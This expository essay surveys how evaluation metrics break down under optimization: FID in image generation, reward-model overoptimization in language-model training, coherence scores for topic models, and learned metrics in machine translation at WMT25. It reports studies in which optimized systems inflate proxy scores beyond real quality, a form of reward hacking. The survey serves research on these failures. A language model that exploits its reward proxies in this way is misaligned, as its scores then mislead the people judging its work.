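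It can also happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, a generator trained using a network pretrained on ImageNet, matched StyleGAN2's FID on portraits but produced more distorted faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that information about the ImageNet categories leaked into its training. They still consider FID dependable for following a single training run and for comparing small changes to one system. Problems arise when researchers compare systems with different designs or training methods, the comparisons for which they most need a metric.

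### Training directly on the distance

Until recently, developers could lower FID only indirectly, by trying changes and keeping those that helped. A reliable estimate takes about 50,000 images, far more than a generator can learn from in one step. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained on FID directly by keeping running statistics on recent images and adjusting the generator using only the latest thousand or so. One of their generators reached an FID of 0.72, which is better than the 1.68 scored by real photographs held out from the training set.

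People disagreed, choosing real photographs more often than the strongest generator's output in a test by Yang and colleagues. But they also preferred the further-trained generators, which had learned from a combination of three distances including FID, to the original versions, so direct optimization had not ruined the pictures. The researchers also trained one small generator on different distances separately. Training on FID lowered its FID from 3.31 to 0.81 and made its images look better. Training on features from newer networks gave images with better object structure, although with one of those networks FID rose to 7.71. FID was therefore a useful target for a while, but a poor guide to which of the improved generators was best.

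In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every generated image. The pattern they found reduced FID from 3.31 to 2.56 even though it left visible marks on the images. They called this failure "Fréchet hacking" and also observed it in ordinary training. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000 of one run, the Inception-based distance improved by 29.4% while the CLIP-based distance worsened by 8.5%. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had recommended checking FID gains against a network not trained on ImageNet, which would have caught the problem here. *AdvFD*'s remedy is to train another network alongside the generator. This network keeps learning to find differences between real and generated images that the fixed networks miss.

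FID can also get worse when images get better. Stable Diffusion 1.5 builds a picture from noise in a series of steps. Using more steps raises its score on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, but also raises its FID against COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) split FID into contributions from separate directions in the 2,048-dimensional space. About two-thirds of the increase lay along a single direction, which they link to simplicity of composition. With more steps, the generator produced more pictures of a single subject, which moved its output further from COCO's cluttered scenes. The higher FID reflected a real difference from the reference photographs, but that difference did not make the individual pictures worse.

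### Two experiments on pushing a proxy too far

Experiments on language models have tracked what happens to the goal as optimization increases. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested using ROUGE to select summaries from up to 2,048 candidates per post, and quality peaked early as the number of candidates grew. In a separate experiment, the same researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the summariser to earn higher scores from a reward model. A penalty kept the summariser close to its original behaviour, and the researchers weakened this penalty in stages.

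People then compared the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but as optimization increased, people liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted the opposite. At the extreme, its predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. So even a proxy trained on human judgements eventually failed, as ROUGE had.

People's judgements cost too much to map this curve in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true goal. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller reward models to serve as proxies. They measured how far optimization had moved a language model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's outputs have the same distribution as before and grows as they diverge. For choosing the best of *n*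 answers, it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b*, where it equals *a*²/4*b*, and returns to its starting level at *d* = *a*/*b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1:

| *d* | Straight line *ad* | Gold score *d*(*a* − *bd*) |
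|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

Someone who tested only up to *d* = 1 would see a nearly straight line and have little reason to expect a peak. The constants here are illustrative. Reaching *d* = 5 would mean choosing among roughly 200 billion answers, and the experiments stopped at 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

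For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) instead. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model did not overoptimize more than a smaller one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton relate the two constants to Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms. Regressional error makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's, which affects *a*. If the errors are normally distributed, it cannot make the gold score fall, so they attribute most of *b* to extremal failure, which occurs as the optimized answers become less like those the proxy learned from. Causal failure would look much like regressional error in their data, and they thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies. They also calculated that retraining the proxy on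 fresh comparisons *k* times during reinforcement learning would add *bd* log *k* to the final score if the constants stayed the same, but would not reduce regressional error.

The gold model makes these measurements cheap, but an experiment that treats its scores as the truth cannot detect the cases where people choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

### How much human judgement does optimization need?

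Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same decline in these methods. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results well, with GPT-4 judging which answers were better. Penalising length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

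The 2022 experiments left open how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer this with a model in which the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*. If developers have *C* comparisons and allow a KL divergence of *K*, the average gain in true quality is at most

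$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pC)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Up to about *K* = log(*pC*), further optimization can still help. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to support more improvement, and developers risk overoptimizing.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter gold model in place of people and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log *C*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line in *C*. A curve in log *C* explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Under both curves, returns from extra comparisons diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *C*), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

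The formula also gives a rough rule for learned metrics. When developers pick the best of *n* answers, *K* is close to log *n*, so the number of candidates worth searching grows roughly in proportion to the number of human comparisons. If the same holds for a whole field, researchers who choose among ten times as many variants need about ten times as many comparisons to keep the search useful.

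## Why did topic models go through two failed measures of quality?

Researchers with a gold reward model can see immediately where a proxy stops working, but fields without one have to pay people to check. Topic-model researchers did so in 2009 and again in 2021, and both times their standard metric did badly.

A topic model is a program that finds recurring themes in a large collection of texts without being given a list of them. The best-known kind, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), dates from 2003. It treats each topic as a set of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and each document as a mixture of topics. In a collection of US legislation, it might find a topic whose most likely words are "doctor", "medicine", "health" and "patient", and estimate that the Affordable Care Act consists mostly of that topic. A person reads the top words and a few of the documents and names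 the topic "healthcare". Political scientists can then test, for example, whether politicians talk more about healthcare after a donation from a drug company.

Most users want themes that people can recognise and name. Nobody has a correct list of a collection's themes for developers to check a model against.

### Held-out likelihood

At first, developers judged topic models by how well they predicted text. They hid some of the documents, trained the model on the rest and calculated how probable the model made the words in the hidden ones. This is the held-out likelihood. Suppose a model estimates that a hidden document is 70% healthcare and 30% taxation, and that "patient" makes up 2% of the words in the first topic and 0.1% in the second. It then gives "patient" a probability of

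$$0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.001 = 0.0143$$

for each word in the document. The metric averages the logarithms of these probabilities, and the model with the higher average wins.

The method works for models of very different designs, and developers also used it to choose the number of topics. But users read the topics, and the method only scores the total probability a model gives each word, summed across topics. Two models could give the word "patient" the same probability with entirely different topics.

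Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested topics on people in *Reading Tea Leaves*. In their word-intrusion test, a person sees a topic's five most likely words shuffled with an intruder, a word that is unlikely in this topic but likely in another, and has to pick out the intruder. Most people quickly pick "apple" out of "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the topic has no clear theme, they can only guess, and will be right about one time in six. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

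The researchers compared LDA with an older method and with the correlated topic model, which extends LDA to allow for topics that often appear together. They trained each on newspaper and Wikipedia articles with 50, 100 and 150 topics, and eight paid online workers did each task. The correlated model usually predicted best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave the words in the hidden documents an average rank of 852 out of about 15,000, compared with 930 for LDA. Yet its topics did worst on word intrusion, and LDA's did best in most cases. Overall, models with a higher likelihood tended to have topics that people found harder to understand.

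The test may have been a little unfair to the correlated model, because an intruder from a closely related topic is hard to spot. But the number of topics also mattered, because adding topics generally raised the likelihood while producing finer topics that were less useful to people. A developer who chose the number by likelihood could easily end up with too many.

The simplest explanation is that likelihood was the wrong metric for topic models from the start, so it probably did not drift. Nobody knows whether it had ever matched readers' judgments, because Chang and colleagues ran the first human validation six years after LDA appeared.

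### A score for words that occur together

Chang and colleagues ended by suggesting that someone could build a computational proxy for human judgement. The one that became standard is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance. For words *a* and *b*,

$$\text{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}$$

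where *P*(*a*) is the share of short stretches of text, often ten words long, that contain *a*, and *P*(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both words. The counts come from a large reference collection such as Wikipedia. The score is 1 if the words only ever occur together, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they never meet. A topic's score is the average over all pairs of its top words.

Suppose "music" and "song" each occur in 10,000 of a million stretches, and 2,000 stretches contain both. That is 20 times the 100 expected by chance, so the score is log 20 / −log 0.002, or about 0.48.

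*Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) validated NPMI against human ratings of the topics from the 2009 study. New workers rated each topic's words on a three-point scale, and the ratings were averaged for each model. When the reference collection was the same kind of text as the modelled documents, the correlation between NPMI and the average ratings was 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.98 for news. The correlation for single topics was lower, at 0.64 and 0.74, but one worker's ratings agreed no better with the other workers' ratings.

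This was a proper validation, and much more than held-out likelihood ever had. But each of the two high correlations rests on only nine averages, from three kinds of model at three sizes, all already in use by 2009. The two human tests also agreed only moderately on single topics. People rated one topic containing "business", "company", "corporation", "shareholder" and "loch" as highly coherent, but only a quarter of them found the intruder, because "loch" also looked like one.

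### Neural topic models outgrow the validation

Developers then moved to neural topic models, which fit topics with neural networks. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, examined 40 papers that introduced such models. In all 40, the developers claimed more coherent topics than earlier models produced, but none had asked people to judge the topics. The researchers called this a validation gap, because the evidence for NPMI came entirely from older models. Some neural models also scored higher than any model in the 2014 data, so developers were relying on NPMI beyond the range of scores that data covered.

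A standard metric should at least let researchers compare results, but NPMI depends heavily on the reference collection, and about three in four of the papers didn't clearly identify which one they used. Several papers counted words as occurring together if they appeared anywhere in the same document, a setting nobody had validated.

Hoyle and colleagues then ran the missing validation. They trained LDA and two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. For each model they tried 164 settings and kept the one with the highest NPMI, much as a developer would. At least fifteen people judged each topic. D-VAE clearly had the best NPMI, averaging 0.256 on Wikipedia against 0.156 for LDA, counting the top five words of each topic. Human judgments did not clearly favor D-VAE. It did better on word intrusion, LDA did better on ratings, and the differences were small.

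The researchers also estimated how often the metrics would mislead a developer. They repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics, treated them as the output of two models, and checked whether a significant difference on the metric came with a meaningful difference in human judgement. Even with the best settings for the best metric, a relative of NPMI called *C*ᵥ, about a fifth of the significant differences came without a meaningful difference in human judgement. For NPMI itself, the share was between 31% and 48%, depending on the texts and the human test.

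NPMI's correlation with human judgement of single topics was still roughly 0.3 to 0.5, which is enough to find some bad topics but too little to decide which of two good models is better. The researchers used NPMI to choose the settings for all three models, so the experiment cannot show how much of the weakness comes from that practice.

### Why obscure topics score well

D-VAE's topics were full of specialist words. One of its highest-scoring topics by NPMI was made up of words from articles on fungi, such as "spore", "basidia", "mycologist" and "hyphae". People said they knew most of the words in about 70% of cases for D-VAE, compared with over 90% for the other two models. Across all the topics, those with higher scores tended to have less familiar words.

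The formula explains part of this. Suppose that two words each occur in a share *p* of the stretches of text, and that a fraction *c* of the stretches containing one also contain the other. Then

$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\log (c/p)}{\log (1/cp)}$$

which rises as *p* falls. "Music" and "song" overlapped a fifth of the time and scored 0.48. If "basidia" and "hyphae" also overlap a fifth of the time, but each occurs in only 100 stretches out of a million, they score 0.70. Rare technical terms also tend to overlap more than common words do, because they have few other uses.

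Lau and colleagues knew about this bias. They had normalised an earlier score to reduce it, and in their examples the correction worked. People gave top marks to a topic about albums and bands and to one about cells and hormones, and the two had nearly equal NPMI scores. But the words in those topics are fairly common. The text that went into the models had also changed by 2021. Chang and colleagues had removed proper nouns from the 2009 text after early trials required too much general knowledge. The text for the 2021 models kept names, and another of D-VAE's highest-scoring topics included "manhattan_project" and "robert_oppenheimer".

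Some of the largest disagreements in the 2021 study came from the newspaper articles:

| Some of the topic's words | Model | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | Found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inc, earns, otc, rev, qtr | D-VAE | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, market, broker | LDA | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | D-VAE | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, county, governor | LDA | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

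The first topic comes from company earnings tables and the second from property listings, where the same words keep appearing side by side. The words in each of the last two topics are obviously related, but may rarely occur within ten words of each other.

NPMI and the human judges may have disagreed partly because some judges didn't know the topics' words. Someone who studies fungi would recognise the fungus topic at once, and even among the paid workers, those who knew its words rated it 2.6 on average, against 2.1 from the rest. When Hoyle and colleagues left out people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's results improved a good deal, but at least one in six of the significant differences in NPMI still had no matching difference in the human judgements.

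Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, tested the same defence with better-qualified judges. They modelled nearly 17,000 articles on the philosophy of science and recruited philosophy students trained in the subject. Of six kinds of model, Top2Vec had the highest *C*ᵥ score but the worst result on word intrusion (69% correct), while BERTopic had the second-lowest *C*ᵥ score and the best result (90%). Some models got harder intruders than others, but correcting for this did not change the order. Only five students did the test, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but unfamiliar vocabulary can hardly explain a reversal that large.

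### Language models in place of readers

Both human tests use only a topic's top words, although users also rely on the model to assign documents to topics. Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, designed a test closer to that use. A person reads 15 keywords and seven documents from a topic and names the category. The person then scores seven further documents from 1 to 5 for how well they fit the category, and ranks them. The topic does well if these judgements put the documents in the same order as the topic model does. In the automated version, ProxAnn, an LLM follows almost the same steps.

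The researchers first checked the test on Wikipedia articles that already had category labels. People agreed closely about these, so low agreement on a model's topic probably means the topic is bad. They then collected judgements on 48 topics from three models, half from Wikipedia and half from summaries of US bills. To validate the LLMs, they set aside one person's answers at a time and checked whether the LLM's answers or that person's were closer to everyone else's. On single documents, the larger LLMs did at least as well as the person in 52% to 71% of cases. The smallest Llama model did so in only 22% of cases on one of the tasks.

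According to the human judges, LDA did at least as well as the newer models. A neural model came second and BERTopic third. For several BERTopic topics, the documents it ranked as most typical were the ones people thought fitted worst. The test put BERTopic at a disadvantage because it rewards fine-grained ranking, while BERTopic sorts documents into groups. BERTopic did better when the researchers asked only whether a document belonged to a topic. Even so, two decades of rising coherence scores had not produced a model that clearly beat LDA in human judgments.

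ProxAnn also distinguishes good topics from bad ones better than NPMI does, though not by as much as the first results suggest. When the larger LLMs ranked topics by quality, their rankings had correlations of 0.19 to 0.51 with the human ranking, while NPMI's correlation was zero or slightly negative. But a single person's ranking correlated with the other people's at 0.41 at best, and at only 0.09 on one of the tasks with bills, so matching one annotator is a low standard for choosing between models. Hoyle and colleagues note that disagreement among several people is a strong sign of a bad topic, and one stand-in annotator cannot show such disagreement.

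### Could the same thing happen a third time?

Developers already use LLMs to judge topics, often in simpler ways than ProxAnn does. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate the coherence of a topic's words from 0 to 5. Such scores can be too coarse. In *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), an LLM gave the same score to topics about students, freedom, women and Russia, although users differed in how they interpreted those topics.

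Validation may also be falling behind new kinds of topic model. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) builds topics from features inside a language model instead of from words, and adapts the intruder test to those features. Hoyle and colleagues did not test ProxAnn on topic models that are themselves LLMs, because these produce readable descriptions but not the document scores that ProxAnn needs. An LLM judge might well be too generous to descriptions that another LLM wrote.

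Karakkaparambil James (2026), in *When Lexical Change Misleads*, found that an LLM judge can agree with people about one topic model but not another. The study used topics that change over time, such as a technology topic that moves from "desktop" to "smartphone". GPT-5.5 and three people judged whether each topic still had the same meaning at the end of the period. For a recent neural model, GPT-5.5's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.50 to 0.72 on three collections. For a dynamic version of LDA from 2006, the correlations were 0.45, −0.09 and −0.19. Each figure rests on only 20 topics, but testing the judge on the neural model alone would have missed its failure on LDA.

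ProxAnn has a stronger basis than NPMI had in 2014, because its validation includes recent models and its makers published the human judgements for others to reuse. But it is also fast enough for developers to use as a target. An LLM can rate all 24 topics from one collection in under an hour, so a developer could run ProxAnn on one candidate model after another. Hoyle and colleagues measured how well it evaluates finished models that nobody had tuned to it. They did not test how well it works when a developer tries 164 settings and keeps the one with the highest ProxAnn score.

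## What happened when translation systems were tuned to the scores that judge them?

Machine-translation researchers have already run the test that ProxAnn still lacks. Many now tune their systems with the same kinds of metrics used to rank the finished systems, and every year people read the translations and check the ranking. Before that, the field used a much simpler metric for two decades.

### Counting shared phrases

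Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), at IBM, introduced that metric in *BLEU*. BLEU works in the opposite direction to ROUGE, measuring how much of a program's output turns up in the reference. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, a computer finds the share *p*ₙ of the translation's sequences that the reference also contains. It then combines the four shares:

$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1 - r/c}\right)$$

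Here *c* is the number of words in the translation and *r* is the number in the reference. The factor *B* lowers the score of short translations, because a program could otherwise score well by translating only the easy words. Researchers usually total the counts over a whole test set, but one sentence is enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose the reference is "the minister resigned on Friday after the vote" and a program writes "the minister resigned on Friday following the vote". The two have the same length, so *B* is 1. The reference contains 7 of the translation's 8 words, 5 of its 7 two-word sequences, 3 of its 6 three-word sequences and 2 of its 5 four-word sequences. The product of those shares is 0.125, and its fourth root, 0.59, is the score. The translation is good, but one synonym has lowered its score by about two-fifths. Writing "before" instead of "following" would have reversed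 the order of events and still scored 0.59.

Papineni and colleagues validated BLEU on Chinese news stories that three programs and two human translators had put into English. Two groups of ten people rated 250 translated sentences. BLEU correlated with the average ratings at 0.99 for the judges who knew only English and 0.96 for those who also knew Chinese. But each correlation was calculated from only five points, one for each program or translator, and the human translators were far better than the programs of 2002.

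Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) noted in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that anyone can cut a translation wherever a two-word sequence fails to match, shuffle the pieces, and keep the same score. The example above breaks into three pieces, which can go in six orders. One of them, "the vote following the minister resigned on Friday", still scores 0.59. A long sentence can have thousands of orders or more with the same score. The paper also described a 2005 evaluation in which the entry that people ranked first came sixth on BLEU. It concluded that BLEU was suitable for following changes to one system but not for comparing systems of very different designs, which is close to the advice that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues later gave about FID.

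BLEU's high correlations with human ratings in the yearly evaluations reassured many researchers. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a few very bad systems could produce such correlations by themselves. Suppose four systems have BLEU scores of 30, 31, 32 and 33, and people rate them 71, 70, 70 and 71. The correlation is zero. Adding one terrible system with a BLEU score of 15 and a rating of 40 widens the range of scores and raises the correlation to 0.99, but BLEU still doesn't help anyone choose among the four good systems.

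None of this changed researchers' habits much. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) surveyed 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that 98.8% reported BLEU. About three-quarters reported no other automatic metric. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 metrics that they said were better. A growing number of papers based their conclusions on BLEU differences alone, without a significance test or human judges.

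### Metrics that learn from human ratings

The metrics that finally displaced BLEU are neural networks trained to predict how a person would rate a translation. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) described one of the first to become popular. A multilingual language model turns the source sentence, the translation and the reference translation into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. A smaller network then compares the lists and predicts the score a person would give.

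*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trains its metric, MetricX, on data from the yearly competitions of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where people have rated the entries since 2006. Google first trains the network on ratings from 0 to 100, given mostly by non-experts between 2015 and 2023 in nearly 50 language pairs. It then adds ratings from professional translators, who mark individual errors and generally count 1 point for a minor one and 5 for a major one. The training set also includes some artificial bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because real systems seldom produce them and the network would otherwise not learn to penalise them.

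Learned metrics agree better with people because they compare meanings. Replacing "after" with "following" should bring only a small penalty, while replacing it with "before" should bring a larger one. Some of these metrics also use the source text, so they depend less on one translator's wording. Developers can also retrain them on ratings of recent systems, which narrows the validation gap seen with NPMI. The title of WMT's 2022 report comparing metrics included the advice "Stop using BLEU".

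The metrics still often disagree with people about single passages. Juraska and colleagues measured how often MetricX-25 put two translations of the same passage in the same order as people did, counting ties. For Japanese to Chinese, it did so 57.7% of the time, up from 53.9% for its predecessor. Ranking whole systems is easier because errors on single passages partly cancel out. MetricX-25's system rankings agreed with people's better than its predecessor's did for Japanese to Chinese, but slightly worse for English to German and English to Spanish.

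### Using the metric to choose the translation

Once metrics could be used to identify good translations, developers began using them to choose among the many translations a language model can produce for the same sentence. In quality-estimation reranking, the metric scores each candidate against the source alone, and the system outputs the one with the highest score.

Some metrics need a reference, which doesn't exist for a new text. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets round this by using the candidates as references for one another. From a set of candidates *C*, the system outputs

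$$\hat{h} = \underset{h \in C}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h' \in C} M(h, h')$$

where *M*(*h*, *h*′) is the score that candidate *h* gets with *h*′ as its reference. The winner is the candidate most like all the others in the metric's terms, so an odd mistranslation that appears only once tends to lose.

Developers also use metrics during training. They filter the training data by score, train the model to prefer the higher-scoring translation in each pair, or use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Human judges have repeatedly confirmed that choosing outputs by a learned metric improves translations. But if developers then evaluate the system with the same metric, the metric's errors have already influenced the translations it scores.

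### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference and measure it in two experiments. In the first, they trained four copies of a small language model, each on 80,000 translated examples from a pool of 10 million. They picked the examples for one copy at random, and used a different metric's scores to pick them for each of the other three. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference, gave 73.0 to the model trained on its selection, 72.1 to the one trained on MetricX's and 67.8 to the one trained on random examples. Filtering helped according to most of the metrics, but their scores could not show which filter was best.

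The second experiment used MBR decoding. A translation model, Tower-v2, produced 20 candidates for each passage, and a metric chose among them. For comparison, the same model also translated greedily, taking the most likely next word at each step. These are the scores for English to Chinese, where the effects were strongest:

| Method of choosing | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
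| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 39.14 |

BLEURT is another learned metric, and XCOMET is a later relative of COMET. Choosing translations by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered BLEURT by 0.34. Choosing them by BLEURT raised BLEURT by 1.44 and lowered COMET by 0.16. A lead of more than one COMET point normally means that people prefer the winner over 90% of the time, but we can't infer that here because the translations were chosen for their COMET scores. The fall in BLEU doesn't show that the translations got worse, since BLEU also drops when a system uses better wording that isn't in the reference.

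The usual precaution is to optimize for one metric and evaluate with another. Pombal and colleagues found that this often fails, because learned metrics have similar designs and are trained on the same ratings. XCOMET scores rose whether the researchers chose the output with COMET or BLEURT, and in the other three translation directions MBR raised the scores on all the learned metrics. The researchers also compared scores passage by passage. When they replaced the model with a larger one, COMET and a word-overlap metric called chrF moved in the same direction on over 70% of passages. When they used COMET to choose the output instead, COMET rose while chrF fell on about a third of passages. Even passages with no change in chrF gained almost two COMET points on average. Choosing with BLEURT distorted COMET scores in the same way, though less. The distortion also appeared when the researchers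 compared COMET with human ratings from 2024.

A proposed correction called MintAdjust uses a statistical model to predict a passage's COMET score from its scores on several other metrics. The model learns from translations that COMET did not help to choose. When a system did use COMET, the prediction replaces the real score. Its developers tested it on the 2024 WMT competition, where a version of Tower-v2 that chose its output by COMET had come first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics but not with human judges. On a measure of agreement with people where 1 is perfect, MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and uncorrected COMET scored 0.8277. Against the strongest rivals, MintAdjust scored 0.6846 and uncorrected COMET scored 0.6775.

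That is a very small gain. A variant that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems did better, at 0.8656. But it was the best of 18 variants on the same test data, so some of its lead is probably luck. The correction is also limited because the other metrics overrate a system that used COMET too. None of the individual alternatives did better than COMET in this test.

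### The 2025 competition

WMT's 2025 competition tested this on 60 systems, 36 from participants and 24 that the organisers added. Most participants built on language models. Eleven teams reported using MBR decoding, and nine mentioned quality estimation. The organisers first ranked the systems with AutoRank, an average of five automatic scores. Three came from learned metrics (XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi) and two from language models that judged each translation without a reference. AutoRank gives the best system a 1, and higher numbers are worse.

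Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published these results in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* and warned that some systems had been optimized for metrics in the average, which could inflate their scores. The organisers averaged several metrics to limit this effect, but they acknowledged that learned metrics tend to agree with one another and that participants might also have optimized for the language-model judges.

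People then judged a selection of the systems in 16 language pairs. In most pairs they marked each error as minor or major and gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report the outcome. Five of the systems for English to Czech show how far the scores could diverge:

| System | XCOMET | GPT-4.1 as judge | AutoRank | Human score |
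|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | 91.5 | 3.4 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | 89.4 | 1.0 | 87.1 |
| Claude 4 | 0.522 | 83.0 | 9.0 | 79.6 |
| GemTrans | 0.596 | 81.8 | 5.1 | 73.2 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | 69.9 | 8.8 | 66.1 |

Laniqo's makers trained the 9-billion-parameter model on pairs of better and worse translations, then chose its outputs with MBR decoding and quality estimation. On the Czech translations, it had the second-highest XCOMET score of the 19 systems that people judged, ahead of Gemini. People ranked Gemini first and Laniqo between 17th and 19th out of 20, counting a human translation. Only one annotator judged the Czech translations, but Laniqo also finished at or near the bottom in most of its other ten language pairs.

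Across all 19 systems, the published scores give a rank correlation with the human scores of roughly 0.40 for XCOMET, 0.80 for AutoRank and 0.95 for GPT-4.1 as a judge. Laniqo and GemTrans, a Google system that used translation metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning, account for about half of the total squared rank differences between XCOMET and the human scores. AutoRank reduced the problem but still placed Laniqo slightly ahead of Claude 4, which people scored 13.5 points higher.

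GPT-4.1's success fits the wider results in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), where large language models did well at ranking systems, while older reference-based metrics were better on single passages. Language-model judges may be better at ranking systems, or fewer developers may have optimized for them so far. These judges also have biases. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, choosing outputs with the judge Prometheus raised the Prometheus score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score. GPT-4.1 ranked its own Czech translations second, while people placed them between seventh and ninth. That may not be favouritism, because a judge built on another company's model ranked them first.

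### Real gains behind inflated scores

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent, came first on AutoRank in every language pair but one. Tencent had trained it using reinforcement learning, with rewards from a larger version of XCOMET and from a language-model judge that used the same method as AutoRank's two judges. Human evaluators ranked it tied for first in only two of the 16 pairs. They ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first, or tied for first, in 14.

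But people rated Shy-hunyuan-MT highly, ranking it second for Czech and Russian, ahead of much larger models. It also won ten language pairs among the "constrained" entries, which have public weights and at most 20 billion parameters. In *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) credit the performance of another system, Algharb, to reinforcement learning and to choosing its output with MBR decoding. People ranked Algharb first for English to Chinese, where AutoRank had put it fourth. Optimizing for a metric can therefore improve translations considerably while raising the metric by more than the improvement justifies. This resembles the early part of the curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, before the gold score peaks.

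How much a team gains seems to depend on what else it does. Kaze-MT had no special training. Its maker used existing models to generate 512 translations of each passage and chose among them by combining the rankings of three learned metrics. For Japanese to Chinese, it came fourth on AutoRank among the systems that people judged, but the human judges placed it between eighth and thirteenth. Without a human evaluation of the same models' ordinary output, nobody can say whether the selection helped.

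The choice of metric can also change a system's style. Google's team found that different mixtures of reward metrics made GemTrans more literal or more creative, and entered the more creative version. A researcher with translation experience later reread 40 of the Serbian documents and marked exceptionally natural passages as well as errors. Exceptionally natural passages made up 5.7% of the words in GemTrans's translations, compared with 4.2% in the human ones, and errors made up 9.6%, compared with 7.8%. Human judges who mark only errors would miss GemTrans's lead in natural passages.

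### Disagreements that tuning does not explain

AutoRank results differed most from human scores in Egyptian Arabic. The four systems with the best AutoRank results all scored below 4 out of 100 with human judges, while GPT-4.1 scored 77. Across the 18 systems, the rank correlation was about −0.27, so systems with better AutoRank results tended to get lower human scores.

Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect, and the judges were instructed to give zero to any passage in the wrong language. General-purpose models not entered as specialised translators, such as Aya Expanse 8B, also scored close to zero, so interference is probably not the main reason for the low scores. Quality-estimation metrics usually don't take the requested language as an input. They had this flaw before anyone optimized for them, but optimization may have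 made it more harmful, because a developer who raises such a score gets no warning that the dialect is wrong.

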